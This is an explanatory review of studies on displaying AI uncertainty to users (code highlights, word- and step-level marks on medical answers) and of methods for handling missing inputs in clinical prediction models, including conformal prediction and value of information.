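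*Shades of Uncertainty* (Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues, 2026) compared a binary mark of uncertainty with colour intensity. The study's model predicts a patient's progress towards Alzheimer's disease over two years and shows this as a band of colour: green for normal cognition, blue for mild impairment and red for Alzheimer's. In the binary version, black rows at the right-hand edge signalled high uncertainty. The continuous version kept this edge strip and also made uncertain colours darker and less saturated, which is close to greying them out.

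In the first study, 37 people, mostly graduate students, each judged 12 predictions, six in each version. On a 10-point scale, they trusted the predictions more with binary marking (7.19 against 6.22) and were more confident in their own decisions (8.70 against 6.83). But when they rated the system after each set of six, they considered it more reliable with continuous marking (6.92 against 4.87). Some found that the blurred colours made the prediction vague. Part of the trouble may be that colour showed both the stage of the disease and the uncertainty.

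The second study had ten experts in neurology, neuroimaging and dementia research. They were also more confident with the binary mark, but they gave the continuous version much higher trust ratings, such as 8.2 against 1.8 for trustworthiness. These ratings may reflect which version the experts preferred rather than how much they trusted each one. On all four trust questions, the averages for the two versions add up to exactly 10 and the standard deviations are identical, as we would expect if the experts had placed each answer on one scale running from one version to the other.

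Reyes and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's judgments were correct, so the studies don't show which version leads to better decisions. The higher confidence with binary marks could be overconfidence, as they suspect, or a reasonable response to a clearer picture. They also report that experts changed their decision in 23 of 66 cases when the format changed, but that count is not reliable because ten experts with six patients each make only 60 comparisons.

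### Highlights in suggested code

An earlier experiment did measure performance. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues asked 30 programmers to correct code written by Codex, an OpenAI model long since replaced. Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of three tasks: one with no highlights in the code, one with highlights on improbable tokens, and one with highlights on the tokens a programmer would probably change.

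The researchers had already asked nine other programmers to correct the same code, six per task, to find the likely changes. They highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. They then set the cut-off for improbable tokens so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text (205 and 203 characters).

| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely changes |
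|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.27 | 9.61 | 8.59 |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Average share of tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Rated usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were significantly faster when the interface highlighted likely changes than when it highlighted improbable tokens (*p* = 0.003). The gain in speed over no highlights was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.066). The number of tests passed did not differ significantly, although the ten-minute limit probably made the results less clear.

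The highlights on improbable tokens often marked correct code, such as "class", "if" and "return", or the names of new variables. A programmer can give a variable many sensible names, so each one is improbable without being a mistake. In one task, by contrast, the highlight for code likely to be changed marked a single "0" that had to be removed.

When the tool highlighted tokens that were likely to be changed, people still left 35% of them unchanged, compared with 54% of the same tokens without highlighting. Highlighting improbable tokens made little difference (74% were left unchanged, compared with 77% without highlighting). Highlighting affected people's edits mainly when it marked tokens they could see were worth changing.

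These likely-change highlights were close to an answer key because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. Poelitz and colleagues similarly used the correct answers to help place their hedges. A real tool would have to predict changes from records of how programmers edited other code, so its highlights would probably be less accurate.

Even good highlights left some participants unsure what to do. One did not know whether to delete the highlighted part or add to it. In interviews, programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities, and most of them disliked a single score for the whole piece of code because it didn't help them find the errors.

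### Marks on words, steps or whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how much detail to show in answers to medical questions. They recruited 275 people online in the US and excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks. The remaining 192, most with university degrees and none in medical jobs, formed four groups of 48. Everyone answered the same eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch, and saw the same AI-written answers, four right and four wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

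One group saw no uncertainty information. The whole-answer group saw a bar showing the model's self-reported uncertainty. The step-level group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score that the model reported and the researchers adjusted. The word-level group saw the text shaded red according to the formula above, with exact values available for each word.

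| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Word-level marks increased agreement with the AI by 5.6 points, but no display changed accuracy significantly. Agreement rose about as much when the AI was right (5.9 points) as when it was wrong (5.6 points). Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the effects on accuracy roughly cancelled out. Agreement was one of about ten outcomes that the researchers compared, so the increase needs confirmation in another experiment.

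The step-level display reduced outside checks. People who saw it opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without a display, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also more likely to report basing their decision on the AI's answer (74.3% against 67.5%). However, the paper's figures for link use conflict. A separate breakdown for the step-level group gives 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which can't average 31.8%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

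People in the step-level group were less confident in their own answers than people without a display, which would normally be a reason to check more. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram in place of outside checks. If so, they were judging the AI's answer by arguments and scores from the same AI. Checking less did not noticeably reduce accuracy in this study, perhaps because checking was hard for people without medical training. One participant reported verifying everything carefully and still got half of the questions wrong.

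The experiment cannot isolate the effect of detail, because each level of detail had its own scoring method and visual design. The rise in agreement could come from marking individual words, from using word probabilities or from the red shading. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that each level needs a different method in practice. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of three realistic displays, but a weaker test of whether more detail generally leads people to agree more.

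The quality of the scores also limits the study. The answers came from gpt-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, and the researchers deliberately left its overconfidence largely uncorrected to reflect what current systems might show. The whole-answer bar showed only 42% uncertainty for the wrong claim that blood clots are a common side effect of the contraceptive Ocella. It showed 75% and 87% for two other wrong answers, but people with the bar still accepted wrong answers about as often as people without it, so better scores might not be enough to change what people do.

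Some participants used the word-level marks as a guide to what needed checking, while others found them distracting and called them "visual noise".

### When readers take unmarked text as checked

If an interface marks some parts of an answer, readers may assume that it has checked the rest. We can assume this of a spell checker, which compares every word with a dictionary and underlines those it doesn't recognise. But none of the scoring methods above compares a claim with a source. Zhang and colleagues warn that a partly highlighted answer could mislead readers in this way, though they did not test this with readers.

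Most words in a fluent answer are probable, so a wrong answer can contain little dark red. This could explain why word-level marks raised agreement in the medical experiment. Villavicencio and colleagues similarly interpret the marks as a form of local reassurance, but their experiment did not test this explanation.

The code experiment offers some evidence that highlighting parts of an output doesn't generally make people neglect the rest. A rough calculation from its published rates suggests that programmers left about 87% of the unmarked code unchanged when likely changes were highlighted, and about the same share of that code when nothing was highlighted. This may not hold for medical answers, because readers can't test them the way programmers can run their code and see it fail.

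In one of the coding tasks, deleting the highlighted "0" made the code pass every test but left a bug in one rare case. Three of the nine programmers who had this highlight submitted code with this bug, compared with three of ten and two of eleven in the other conditions. They submitted it after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 and 7.5 minutes in the other conditions. These groups are too small to show whether the highlight made people stop looking for bugs.

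Unmarked text is most dangerous to trust when a model repeats the same falsehood. If all 20 repeated answers wrongly give 1901 as the year of Curie's prize, none contradicts the claim, so its uncertainty is 0. A method that measures agreement between answers will score such a consistent error as safe, however many answers it collects.

Of the 2,000 claims, 1,562 had an uncertainty below 0.2, and the annotators found that 5.8% of those were wrong. These roughly 90 false claims made up about a quarter of all the errors, and even the strictest cut-off that Zhang and colleagues suggest would leave them unmarked.

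Zhang and colleagues hope that a model's internal activations contain signs of doubt that don't appear in its text. There is little reason to expect SpanUQ to find these signs, because it learned from scores that treat a falsehood as certain when the model repeats it. Its results don't suggest that it finds them. Among the 40% of claims that SpanUQ rated most certain, 6.3% were wrong, which is no better than the 5.8% for claims on which the model's repeated answers largely agreed.

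Designers have several possible responses, and the evidence for them is uneven:

- **Choose a more relevant signal.** Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this when they highlighted likely changes instead of improbable tokens. It worked better than the improbable tokens, but not clearly better than no highlights.
- **Explain each mark.** Programmers in the same study asked for this, but the researchers did not test it. The step-level display in the medical experiment did show the arguments behind an answer, and people who saw it checked outside sources less.
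- **Let readers set the cut-off.** Everyone in the word-level group had this control, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the marks.
- **Warn that unmarked text may be wrong.** Zhang and colleagues recommend this, along with avoiding any design that makes unmarked text look verified. They tested neither with readers.

None of these would identify a falsehood that the model repeats every time. To catch one, the system has to compare claims with an outside source. Zhang and colleagues propose checking only the most uncertain claims to save time and money, but this would miss the confident fabrications. Even if the system corrected every error among the 20 most uncertain claims in 100, about 8 wrong claims would remain among the other 80, so it would also need to check some of the claims that look safe.

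The interface could then label each claim "source agrees", "source disagrees" or "not checked", so readers would no longer have to guess what a missing mark means. None of the four studies tested such a display, and the step-level results are a reason to measure whether people who see the labels still open the sources.

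## How a missing input widens the range

A recommendation can also be weak because the system lacked data. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* describes a tool that used the electronic record of a patient under anaesthetic to calculate their risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. The model could not calculate a risk if a value was missing, and the doctor could not ask the patient for it.

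To compare the alternatives, suppose the ward's tool uses this invented formula:

stay in days = 8 + 3 × frailty + 1 × marker + noise

Both inputs are on a standardized scale, where 0 is the average patient and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The noise is the part of the stay that neither input explains, and its standard deviation is 1 day. Frail patients tend to have high marker values, with a correlation of 0.8. A new patient has a marker value of 1 but no recorded frailty score.

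The tool could refuse to predict until someone enters the score. That avoids false precision, but ward staff may have to decide without its help.

It could insert the average frailty, 0, which gives a prediction of 9 days. *Predicting venous thromboembolism among hospitalized adults*, the plan for a blood-clot risk model, similarly fills in missing values with the median. It could also insert the patient's own last recorded value. *Dynamic survival prediction of end-stage kidney disease using random survival forests* tested its model this way because clinicians often rely on earlier results when a new one is unavailable.

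The tool could also estimate frailty from the marker. With a correlation of 0.8, a patient whose marker is 1 has an expected frailty of 0.8, so the prediction is 8 + 2.4 + 1 = 11.4 days. *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, a study of bloodstream infections, trained random forests (large collections of decision trees) to estimate missing inputs from the other inputs. It didn't use the outcome for these estimates, because nobody knows the outcome yet at the bedside.

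Finally, the developer could train a second model on the marker alone. In that model, the marker's effect would be 3.4 days, because the marker partly stands in for frailty, and the prediction would again be 11.4 days. The two approaches agree because all the relationships here are linear. Both predictions exceed the ward's 10-day limit, unlike the one that uses the average.

The better options take more preparation. A tool with ten inputs has 1,024 possible combinations of present and missing inputs, and each would need its own model. Many methods for estimating missing values also require immediate access to data from similar patients, as Nijman and colleagues note in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2020*.

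### What a single filled-in value hides

Now suppose that frailty and the marker are unrelated, so the best single estimate of a missing frailty score is the average. Two patients have an average marker. One has a measured frailty of 0, and the other has no score, so the tool fills in the average, 0. It predicts 8 days for both. If it treats the filled-in value as a measurement, it also gives both the same 90% range, 8 days plus or minus 1.64. That range would contain the actual stay for 90% of patients like the first but only about 40% of patients like the second.

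Multiple imputation avoids this by drawing several plausible values instead of one and running the model on each. Here are five possible draws for the second patient:

| Drawn frailty | Predicted stay | Chance of a stay over 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | 4.1 days | under 0.1% |
| −0.5 | 6.5 days | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 8.0 days | 2% |
| 0.5 | 9.5 days | 31% |
| 1.3 | 11.9 days | 97% |
| Average | 8.0 days | 26% |

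The average prediction is still 8 days, but the chance of a stay longer than 10 days rises from 2% to 26%, which is above the ward's 20% threshold for booking. The chance rises because a very frail patient is almost certain to stay that long, and the possibility that the patient is very fit can't offset this, since the chance can't fall below zero.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, used five draws for each missing value. It suggests that a live tool could report the range of resulting probabilities along with their average. However, five draws are few for estimating a range. If the draws come from the right distribution, the patient's real frailty is equally likely to fall in any of the six gaps below, between and above them. The lowest and highest draws therefore enclose it only four times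 in six, or 67%. Reaching 90% would take 19 draws.

The predictions run from 4.1 to 11.9 days, but this spread also leaves out the random variation of the actual stay around whichever prediction is closest to the truth. To build a prediction interval, the developer has to add a random error to each draw.

*Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, says that multiple imputation is usually recommended when developers are building a model, although a single estimate can also perform well. Missing inputs are harder to handle in live use. The blood-clot protocol specifies the median partly because multiple imputation would probably require running extra models in real time.

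### How much wider the range should be

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, derive the length of the shortest valid range for a linear model with normally distributed inputs:

*L* = 2*z* √(βᵀΣβ + σ²)

For a 90% range, *z* is 1.645. β contains the effects of the missing inputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. Σ describes how much the missing inputs still vary among patients with the same observed values. Observed inputs add nothing under the square root because the model already accounts for them.

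If the frailty score is missing and the marker is unrelated to it, the sum under the root is 3² × 1 + 1 = 10. Its square root is 3.16, and multiplying by 1.645 gives a half-width of 5.20 days. If the inputs correlate at 0.8, knowing the marker leaves 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 of the variance in frailty unexplained. The sum falls to 9 × 0.36 + 1 = 4.24, and the half-width falls to 3.39 days.

| Missing input | Half-width if inputs are unrelated | Half-width if they correlate at 0.8 |
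|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 days | 1.64 days |
| Marker | 2.33 days | 1.92 days |
| Frailty | 5.20 days | 3.39 days |
| Both | 5.46 days | 6.54 days |

The number of missing inputs doesn't reliably predict the width of the range. In the first column, one missing input adds either 0.7 or 3.6 days to the half-width, depending on how much that input affects the prediction. Correlation between the two inputs narrows the range when only one is missing, but widens it when both are, because patients with high frailty also tend to have high markers and the two effects add up.

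The standard deviation of 3.16 days equals the larger error in the first ward example, although here the missing input is the frailty score rather than the marker. As in that example, the ward should book if the predicted stay is 8 days. With the correlated marker, the standard deviation is 2.06 days and the chance of a stay over 10 days is about 17% for the same prediction, so the ward should not book.

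The tool can give the shorter range only if it uses the correlation. If it inserts the average frailty for everyone, its errors have a standard deviation of 3.16 days even when the inputs correlate at 0.8, and the range must extend the full 5.20 days on either side.

Hiding an input can widen the ideal range for some patients and narrow it for others. In *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates*, Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) prove that hiding an input never reduces the average variance of the outcome if values go missing purely by chance and their absence gives no further information about the outcome. But they also give a model in which hiding an input reduces the variance in some individual cases. If length of stay varied far more among very frail patients, for example, learning that a patient was very frail could widen the range.

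### The median against more complex methods

When a patient's value is missing, a tool that predicts cardiovascular disease can fill in the average or estimate the value from the patient's other characteristics. *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice* (Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods in two groups of patients. The estimates also used some characteristics that the risk model did not.

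| Measure | Average | Estimate from other characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| C-index | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Calibration slope | 0.92 | 1.01 |

The error is measured on the weighted sum of inputs that the model uses to calculate risk. The c-index is roughly the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who later has the disease than to one who doesn't. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower value means the predicted risks are too extreme. The personalized estimate was better on all three measures, but calibration got worse when the estimate came from a different group of patients. Nijman and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to update the imputation model when they introduce it in a new setting.

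Berkelmans, Read and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion with much more data in *Population median imputation was noninferior to complex approaches for imputing missing values*. They developed their models on 419,533 people in a Swedish diabetes registry and tested them on 226,953 in a Scottish one. They compared five methods for handling missing inputs. Two used separate models for each combination of available inputs, one estimated missing values from the other inputs, one inserted the median, and one relied on published effects and population statistics. All five had c-statistics (the same measure as the c-index) of about 0.82 in the Swedish data and 0.74 in the Scottish data. The methods differed only when they deleted the most important input, age, at random.

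The exception fits the formula, because age is a main input here, as frailty is on the ward, and a crude guess does little harm only when the missing input is minor. The results support using the median as an easy way to get a point prediction when the main inputs are present. They don't justify showing the same range for everyone, because a c-statistic measures how well a model ranks patients and may barely change even when some patients' ranges should be twice as wide.

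### Average coverage and coverage by pattern

Split conformal prediction, which builds ranges from a model's errors on held-out cases, keeps its average coverage guarantee when a developer fills in missing inputs. Zaffran and colleagues proved in 2023 that this holds no matter why the inputs are missing and for almost any way of filling them in. The tool has to treat the held-out cases and the new case alike so that they remain exchangeable.

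Average coverage can hide very poor coverage for some patterns of missing inputs. Suppose the ward's inputs are unrelated to one another, the tool replaces each missing input with its average, and a conformal range of the same width for every patient has 90% coverage overall. That range would be the prediction plus or minus 2.04 days.

| Inputs present | Share of patients | Half-width needed for 90% | Coverage at ±2.04 days |
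|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 1.64 days | 96% |
| Frailty only | 10% | 2.33 days | 85% |
| Marker only | 10% | 5.20 days | 48% |
| All patients | 100% | – | 90% |

For most patients without a frailty score, the actual length of stay falls outside the predicted range. Zaffran and colleagues call this an equity problem, since a patient shouldn't get a less reliable range because a device failed or someone forgot to fill in a form.

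In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in simulated data with ten inputs. Ranges on imputed data covered 90.6% of outcomes on average but only 61.8% for the worst pattern of missing inputs. Methods that let the width vary don't necessarily solve the problem. In simulations by Zaffran and colleagues, the ranges from conformalized quantile regression barely widened as more inputs went missing, and coverage fell, even though the model received a flag for each missing input.

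Calibrating by the number of missing inputs doesn't work either. If the ward put everyone with one missing input into a single group, the range would need a half-width of about 4.09 days. It would then cover the stays of nearly all patients without a marker, but only 80% of those without a frailty score. A separate list of errors for each exact pattern of missing inputs would be valid, but with ten inputs most of the 1,024 lists would be too short to give a finite range.

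### Matching the held-out cases to the new one

The remedy that Zaffran and colleagues propose is to hide inputs from the held-out patients until they resemble the new patient. Suppose the ward has 1,000 held-out patients in the proportions above, and the new patient has a marker but no frailty score. The exact version works like this:

1. Train the imputation rule and the model as usual.
2. Keep the held-out patients who have every input that the new patient has. The 800 complete patients and the 100 with only a marker qualify. The 100 with only a frailty score do not.
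3. Delete the frailty scores of the 800 complete patients, so that all 900 have the same missingness pattern as the new patient.
4. Fill in the missing scores, run the model and record its errors.
5. Take the error at the corrected position and use it to build the range.

The 900 errors now measure how well the tool predicts without a frailty score, so the range is close to the 5.20 days on either side that the formula gives. The model doesn't need retraining, and the ward can reuse the result for every later patient with the same inputs missing.

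The exact version has too few usable cases when there are many inputs. If each of ten inputs is missing half the time, only about 1 patient in 1,000 has all ten. A ward with 100 held-out patients would probably have none it could use for a new patient with all ten inputs, so the range would be infinitely wide.

The nested version keeps every held-out patient and hides the inputs that the new patient lacks from each one's record, where any inputs already missing stay missing. The 100 held-out patients with only a frailty score then have neither input, so they no longer match the new patient. When the method uses one of them, it also temporarily hides the new patient's marker, predicts a range without it, and widens or narrows that range by the held-out patient's conformity score. This gives one lower end and one upper end for each held-out patient. For a 90% target, the final range runs from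 roughly the 10th percentile of the lower ends to the 90th percentile of the upper ends.

This widens the ranges, because some of these ends come from predictions made with less information than is available for the new patient. When 20% of values were missing in the simulations, the exact version's ranges approached the ideal length as the training data grew, while the nested version's stayed too wide. At 40% missing, however, the nested ranges were narrower and less variable, because the exact version had so few cases left.

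Zaffran and colleagues also tested both versions on 28,855 severely injured patients. The model used seven inputs to predict their platelet levels on arrival at hospital, which help show who will need a transfusion. For every pattern of missing inputs with more than 200 patients, masking brought coverage closer to 90% than the ordinary method did, and its ranges were shorter on average.

The proof for the exact version assumes that values are missing completely at random and that, once all the inputs are known, which ones were missing gives no further information about the outcome. The nested version also assumes that each extra missing input widens the spread of likely outcomes. Even then, the 2023 proof covers only a slightly modified version of the method. A later proof covers a more general version but, as Fan and colleagues point out, guarantees only 80% coverage for a 90% target.

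### Why the value is missing

*Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a literature review, explains the three standard mechanisms with clinical examples:

- Values are missing completely at random when their absence has nothing to do with the patient, as when someone drops a test tube.
- They are missing at random, a confusing name, when their absence depends only on information the tool does have. Younger people may be less likely to have a blood pressure reading, for example, but the tool knows their age.
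- They are missing not at random when their absence depends on the missing value itself or on something else that nobody recorded. People with high blood pressure may miss an appointment because of headaches.

According to the review, the first mechanism is rare. Doctors order many tests because they suspect an abnormal result, so a result may be missing because the patient looked well. If nobody recorded that impression, the value is missing not at random. *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* separates five tests that hospitals should collect from every patient, such as sodium, from seven that they collect more selectively, such as troponin, a sign of heart damage.

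Suppose the ward measures the marker mainly in patients who look ill, so that tested patients average 0.5 and untested patients average −1. If the tool fills in the tested patients' average for untested patients, its predictions for them will be 1.5 days too long on average. Widening the range could restore coverage, but the range would still be centred too high.

A missing marker value can also predict the outcome directly. Patients who look well may go home sooner than others with the same frailty and marker values. Masking can't reproduce this difference, because deleting the marker value of a patient who looked ill doesn't make them a patient who looked well. A model can learn some of the difference if its inputs include whether the value is missing. The blood-clot protocol does this for categorical inputs by treating "missing/unknown" as a separate category.

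Zaffran and colleagues (2024) used simulations to test how much these assumptions matter. A general version of nested masking kept its coverage in 5 settings with values missing at random and 11 with values missing not at random. It did not keep its coverage when a value's absence gave extra information about the outcome, unless the imputation was accurate enough. A missing test is therefore more dangerous for a hospital tool when its absence reflects a doctor's judgment.

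The paper also proves that a method can't drop the assumptions and still give useful ranges for rare patterns. If a share *p* of patients have a pattern and there are *n* past cases, any method with guaranteed 90% coverage for every pattern, whatever the data, must return an infinitely wide range with a probability of at least

0.9 − *p*√(*n* + 1)

For a pattern that 1 patient in 1,000 has, and with 1,000 past cases, the formula gives about 87%. Assuming only that values are missing completely at random does not remove the limit, nor does assuming only that their absence adds no information about the outcome. For a pattern that 10% of patients have, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no limit and the ward can calibrate that group separately.

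### Newer methods

More recent work tries to use all the held-out cases without nested masking's extra width, or to handle values that are not missing completely at random. In *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data*, Kong, Liu and Yang (2025) give more weight to held-out cases that resemble the new one, including in which values are missing. Their suggested scheme ranks the cases from closest to farthest and counts each one 1% less than the one before it, so the 70th counts about half as much as the first. Their general bound on coverage falls below the target by an amount that depends on how much the weighted cases still differ from the new one. A second version also adapts the range to the patient's observed values.

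Fan and colleagues' method fills in missing values in the held-out cases with random draws, then hides the inputs that the new patient lacks. This uses every held-out case and every input the new patient has. The filled-in cases may differ from real patients with the same missing inputs, so the method gives more weight to cases that resemble those patients. With the correct weights, the guarantee holds for all three mechanisms, provided that the imputation can produce every value that real patients might have. In practice, the weights are estimates from a classifier trained to distinguish the filled-in cases from real patients with the same missing inputs.

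In the simulations with ten inputs, half of them missing, these ranges were about 30% narrower than the nested ones and still met the coverage target. On a real dataset about the strength of concrete, from which the researchers deleted values at random, they were 10% to 12% narrower. Leaving out the weights made little difference in the simulated data, lowering coverage for the worst pattern only to about 89%. The weights should matter more when values are not missing completely at random, but then the classifier also has a harder difference to learn.

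A second paper, by Fan, Vo and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Imputation*, avoids filling in values at all. It uses decision trees that can process an incomplete case directly. The method describes each case by the output of every tree, together with flags for the missing inputs, and learns from the held-out cases how large the error allowance should be for each description. Different versions of the method have different guarantees:

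- The first has the target coverage among all patients who lack a particular input, whatever else they lack. On the ward, this would mean 90% coverage among patients without a frailty score.
- The second has the target coverage for each complete pattern that appears in the held-out data.
- The third covers every possible pattern, but only approximately. The possible shortfall depends on the amount of data and on how well the trees and flags distinguish that pattern from others.

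The researchers tested the third version on a problem similar to the ward's, predicting length of stay in intensive care from 300 inputs. They used 1,000 held-out cases, and the test patients had 50 different patterns of missing inputs. The average shortfall from 90% coverage across the patterns was less than half a percentage point. When the researchers replaced the tree outputs with imputed values and kept the flags, the average shortfall was 4.9 points, with ranges of about the same length, and coverage was below 90% for 27 of the 50 patterns.

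Two other methods had slightly smaller coverage shortfalls than the tree-based one, but their ranges were wider. The tree-based method did worst, with coverage below 85%, on patterns of missing values that hardly ever appeared in the held-out data. For a patient with such a pattern, obtaining one of the missing values may both narrow the range and move the patient into a more common pattern, for which the hospital has enough past cases to check the coverage.

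## Showing users what is missing and what it changes

Ward staff can fill a gap in a patient's record only if they know about it. The table lists five signals an interface could give them, from least to most informative. The example patient has a predicted stay of 8 days, an average marker value and no frailty score, and the marker and frailty score are unrelated.

| Signal | What the screen shows | What staff still don't know |
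|---|---|---|
| General notice | "Some information is missing" | Which information, and whether it matters |
| Name of the input | "Frailty score missing" | What the tool used in its place |
| Marked estimate | "Frailty 0 (estimated, 90% range −1.6 to 1.6)" | How much the estimate affects the predicted stay |
| Range with and without the input | "2.8 to 13.2 days. A frailty score would cut the width from about 10 days to 3" | Whether a narrower range would change the booking |
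| Input most worth obtaining | "Measure frailty before you decide" | Why, unless the screen also shows the range |

A general notice is the easiest to build, but staff may soon ignore it if most records have a gap somewhere. It is also the same whether a marker or a frailty score is missing, although a missing frailty score widens the range far more.

Naming a missing input lets staff supply it and exposes assumptions that would otherwise look like facts. *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* tested QRISK3 and filled gaps the way the tool does in practice, counting women with no recorded smoking status as non-smokers and women with no diabetes record as not having diabetes. Showing "smoking status not recorded" lets a doctor know to ask the patient, which takes seconds. If the screen shows "non-smoker" instead, the doctor has no reason to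 ask, and the tool will underestimate the risk if the patient smokes.

An interface that labels a missing input as estimated should also show the estimate's range. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* describes a study in which 761 people had no systolic blood pressure reading. The researchers considered estimating the missing values, but the other inputs explained only 11% of the variation in blood pressure, so each estimate would have been uncertain by about 37 mmHg in either direction. An estimate of 130 would have had a range of about 93 to 167. The researchers left these people out, but a live tool that showed only "130 (estimated)" would make a near-guess look like useful information.

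A tool can show how a missing input affects the result by running the model on many plausible values of that input. *Comparing imputation approaches to handle systematically missing inputs in risk calculators* did this for SCORE2, a cardiovascular risk calculator, with records from 359 women at a hospital in Bern. The output is a distribution of possible risks, which the researchers suggest using as a first indication, not as a replacement for the full calculation.

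The range with the input is harder to show accurately because its position depends on the missing value. If the ward's patient has a frailty score of 0, the range will be 6.4 to 9.6 days. If the score is 1.3, it will be 10.3 to 13.5 days. The tool can show staff in advance that the range will be narrower, but not what its endpoints will be.

### Which missing input is worth obtaining

Value of information is how much learning something is expected to reduce the loss from a decision. To calculate it, the tool takes the expected loss from the best action now and subtracts the expected loss from choosing the best action after learning the missing value.

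The patient with no frailty score has a 26% chance of staying more than 10 days. Booking a rehabilitation place has the lower expected loss, at 0.74 units. The table shows what would happen if staff measured the score first, for each of the five plausible scores used earlier.

| Possible frailty score | Chance of a stay over 10 days | Cost of booking regardless | Cheaper action once staff know the score | Cost of that action |
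|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | under 0.1% | 1.00 | Do not book | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | under 0.1% | 1.00 | Do not book | 0.00 |
| 0 | 2% | 0.98 | Do not book | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.69 | Book | 0.69 |
| 1.3 | 97% | 0.03 | Book | 0.03 |
| Average | 26% | 0.74 | – | 0.16 |

Averaging over all possible scores instead of these five gives the same rounded costs, so learning the score saves about 0.58 units. All of this saving comes from patients for whom the score changes the decision. When the score is known, the ward should book only if the predicted stay is above about 9.2 days, so measuring the score would avoid a booking 65% of the time.

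Now suppose the patient has an average frailty score but no marker. The predicted stay is again 8 days, but the chance of a long stay is only 8%. The ward should not book, and the expected cost is 0.31. Learning the marker would change that decision only 12% of the time and would cut the expected cost by about 0.10, to 0.21.

A measurement is worthwhile only if these savings outweigh the staff time and delay it requires. If those amount to 0.2 units for each measurement, the ward should measure frailty but not the marker.

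For these two patients, the one with the wider range also has the more useful missing input. That isn't always so, as a patient with a predicted stay of 16 days shows:

| Missing input | Predicted stay | 90% range | Expected cost now | Expected cost after learning the input | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frailty | 8 days | 2.8 to 13.2 days | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Marker | 8 days | 5.7 to 10.3 days | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
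| Frailty | 16 days | 10.8 to 21.2 days | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The 16-day patient's range is more than 10 days wide, but all of it lies above the 10-day limit, so the ward will almost certainly book whatever the frailty score turns out to be. If the interface listed patients with the widest ranges first, staff would measure this patient's frailty before the other patient's marker, although measuring the marker is worth more than ten times as much.

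This calculation requires an estimate of how bad each of the two mistakes would be, which many hospitals have never written down. It also covers only one decision, and a physiotherapist might need the 16-day patient's frailty score for reasons unrelated to the booking.

A tool can use a rougher signal that does not require costs. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) ranked patient records by how much of the uncertainty in their risk came from missing inputs, then sent the top 30% for review. Among the remaining records, the AUC (how well the model ranks people by risk) rose by 0.013 in one dataset and 0.061 in another. The ranking therefore picked out records on which the model did worse than average. The gain is for the records that nobody reviewed, so it doesn't show that review improved predictions for the others.

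### An intensive care display

HEART is a decision-support system for an intensive care unit that treats patients after heart and lung surgery. It estimates each patient's risk of complications such as stroke, kidney failure and prolonged ventilation, and missing data can make those estimates very uncertain. In *The HEART Interface*, Nourani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe designing the system's screens with clinicians and AI experts over 16 months.

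The unit overview gives each patient coloured labels, such as red for a high risk of kidney failure and yellow for a moderate risk of stroke. It normally leaves out minimal risks, but it shows one when the uncertainty is large enough that the risk might be moderate.

The screen for a single patient has a bar from 0 to 100% for each complication, with a dot for the estimate and a line for the range around it. If the range crosses from one risk category into another, the bar gets a dashed outline. A separate scale shows where the categories begin and end.

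The outline is a simple way to mark uncertainty that might matter. It appears whenever the range crosses a category boundary, however narrow the range is, so a wide range that stays within the high-risk category gets no outline. Width was also a poor guide in the statin example at the start, where only the wider of the two intervals settled the decision. The outline is cruder than value of information because it looks the same whether the range barely touches the next category or lies half inside it. It also doesn't show a doctor which missing value would settle the question.

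Showing borderline minimal risks also has a drawback. A missing laboratory result can widen a range enough to add a label to the overview, and Nourani and colleagues list alarm fatigue among the problems these teams already face. A unit that adopted the rule would need to check how many of the extra labels were useful.

The researchers assessed HEART with an expert walkthrough, in which specialists work through the screens. A walkthrough can reveal confusing elements before a hospital installs a system. Testing whether the ranges and outlines improve care would require comparing HEART with a version that lacks them.

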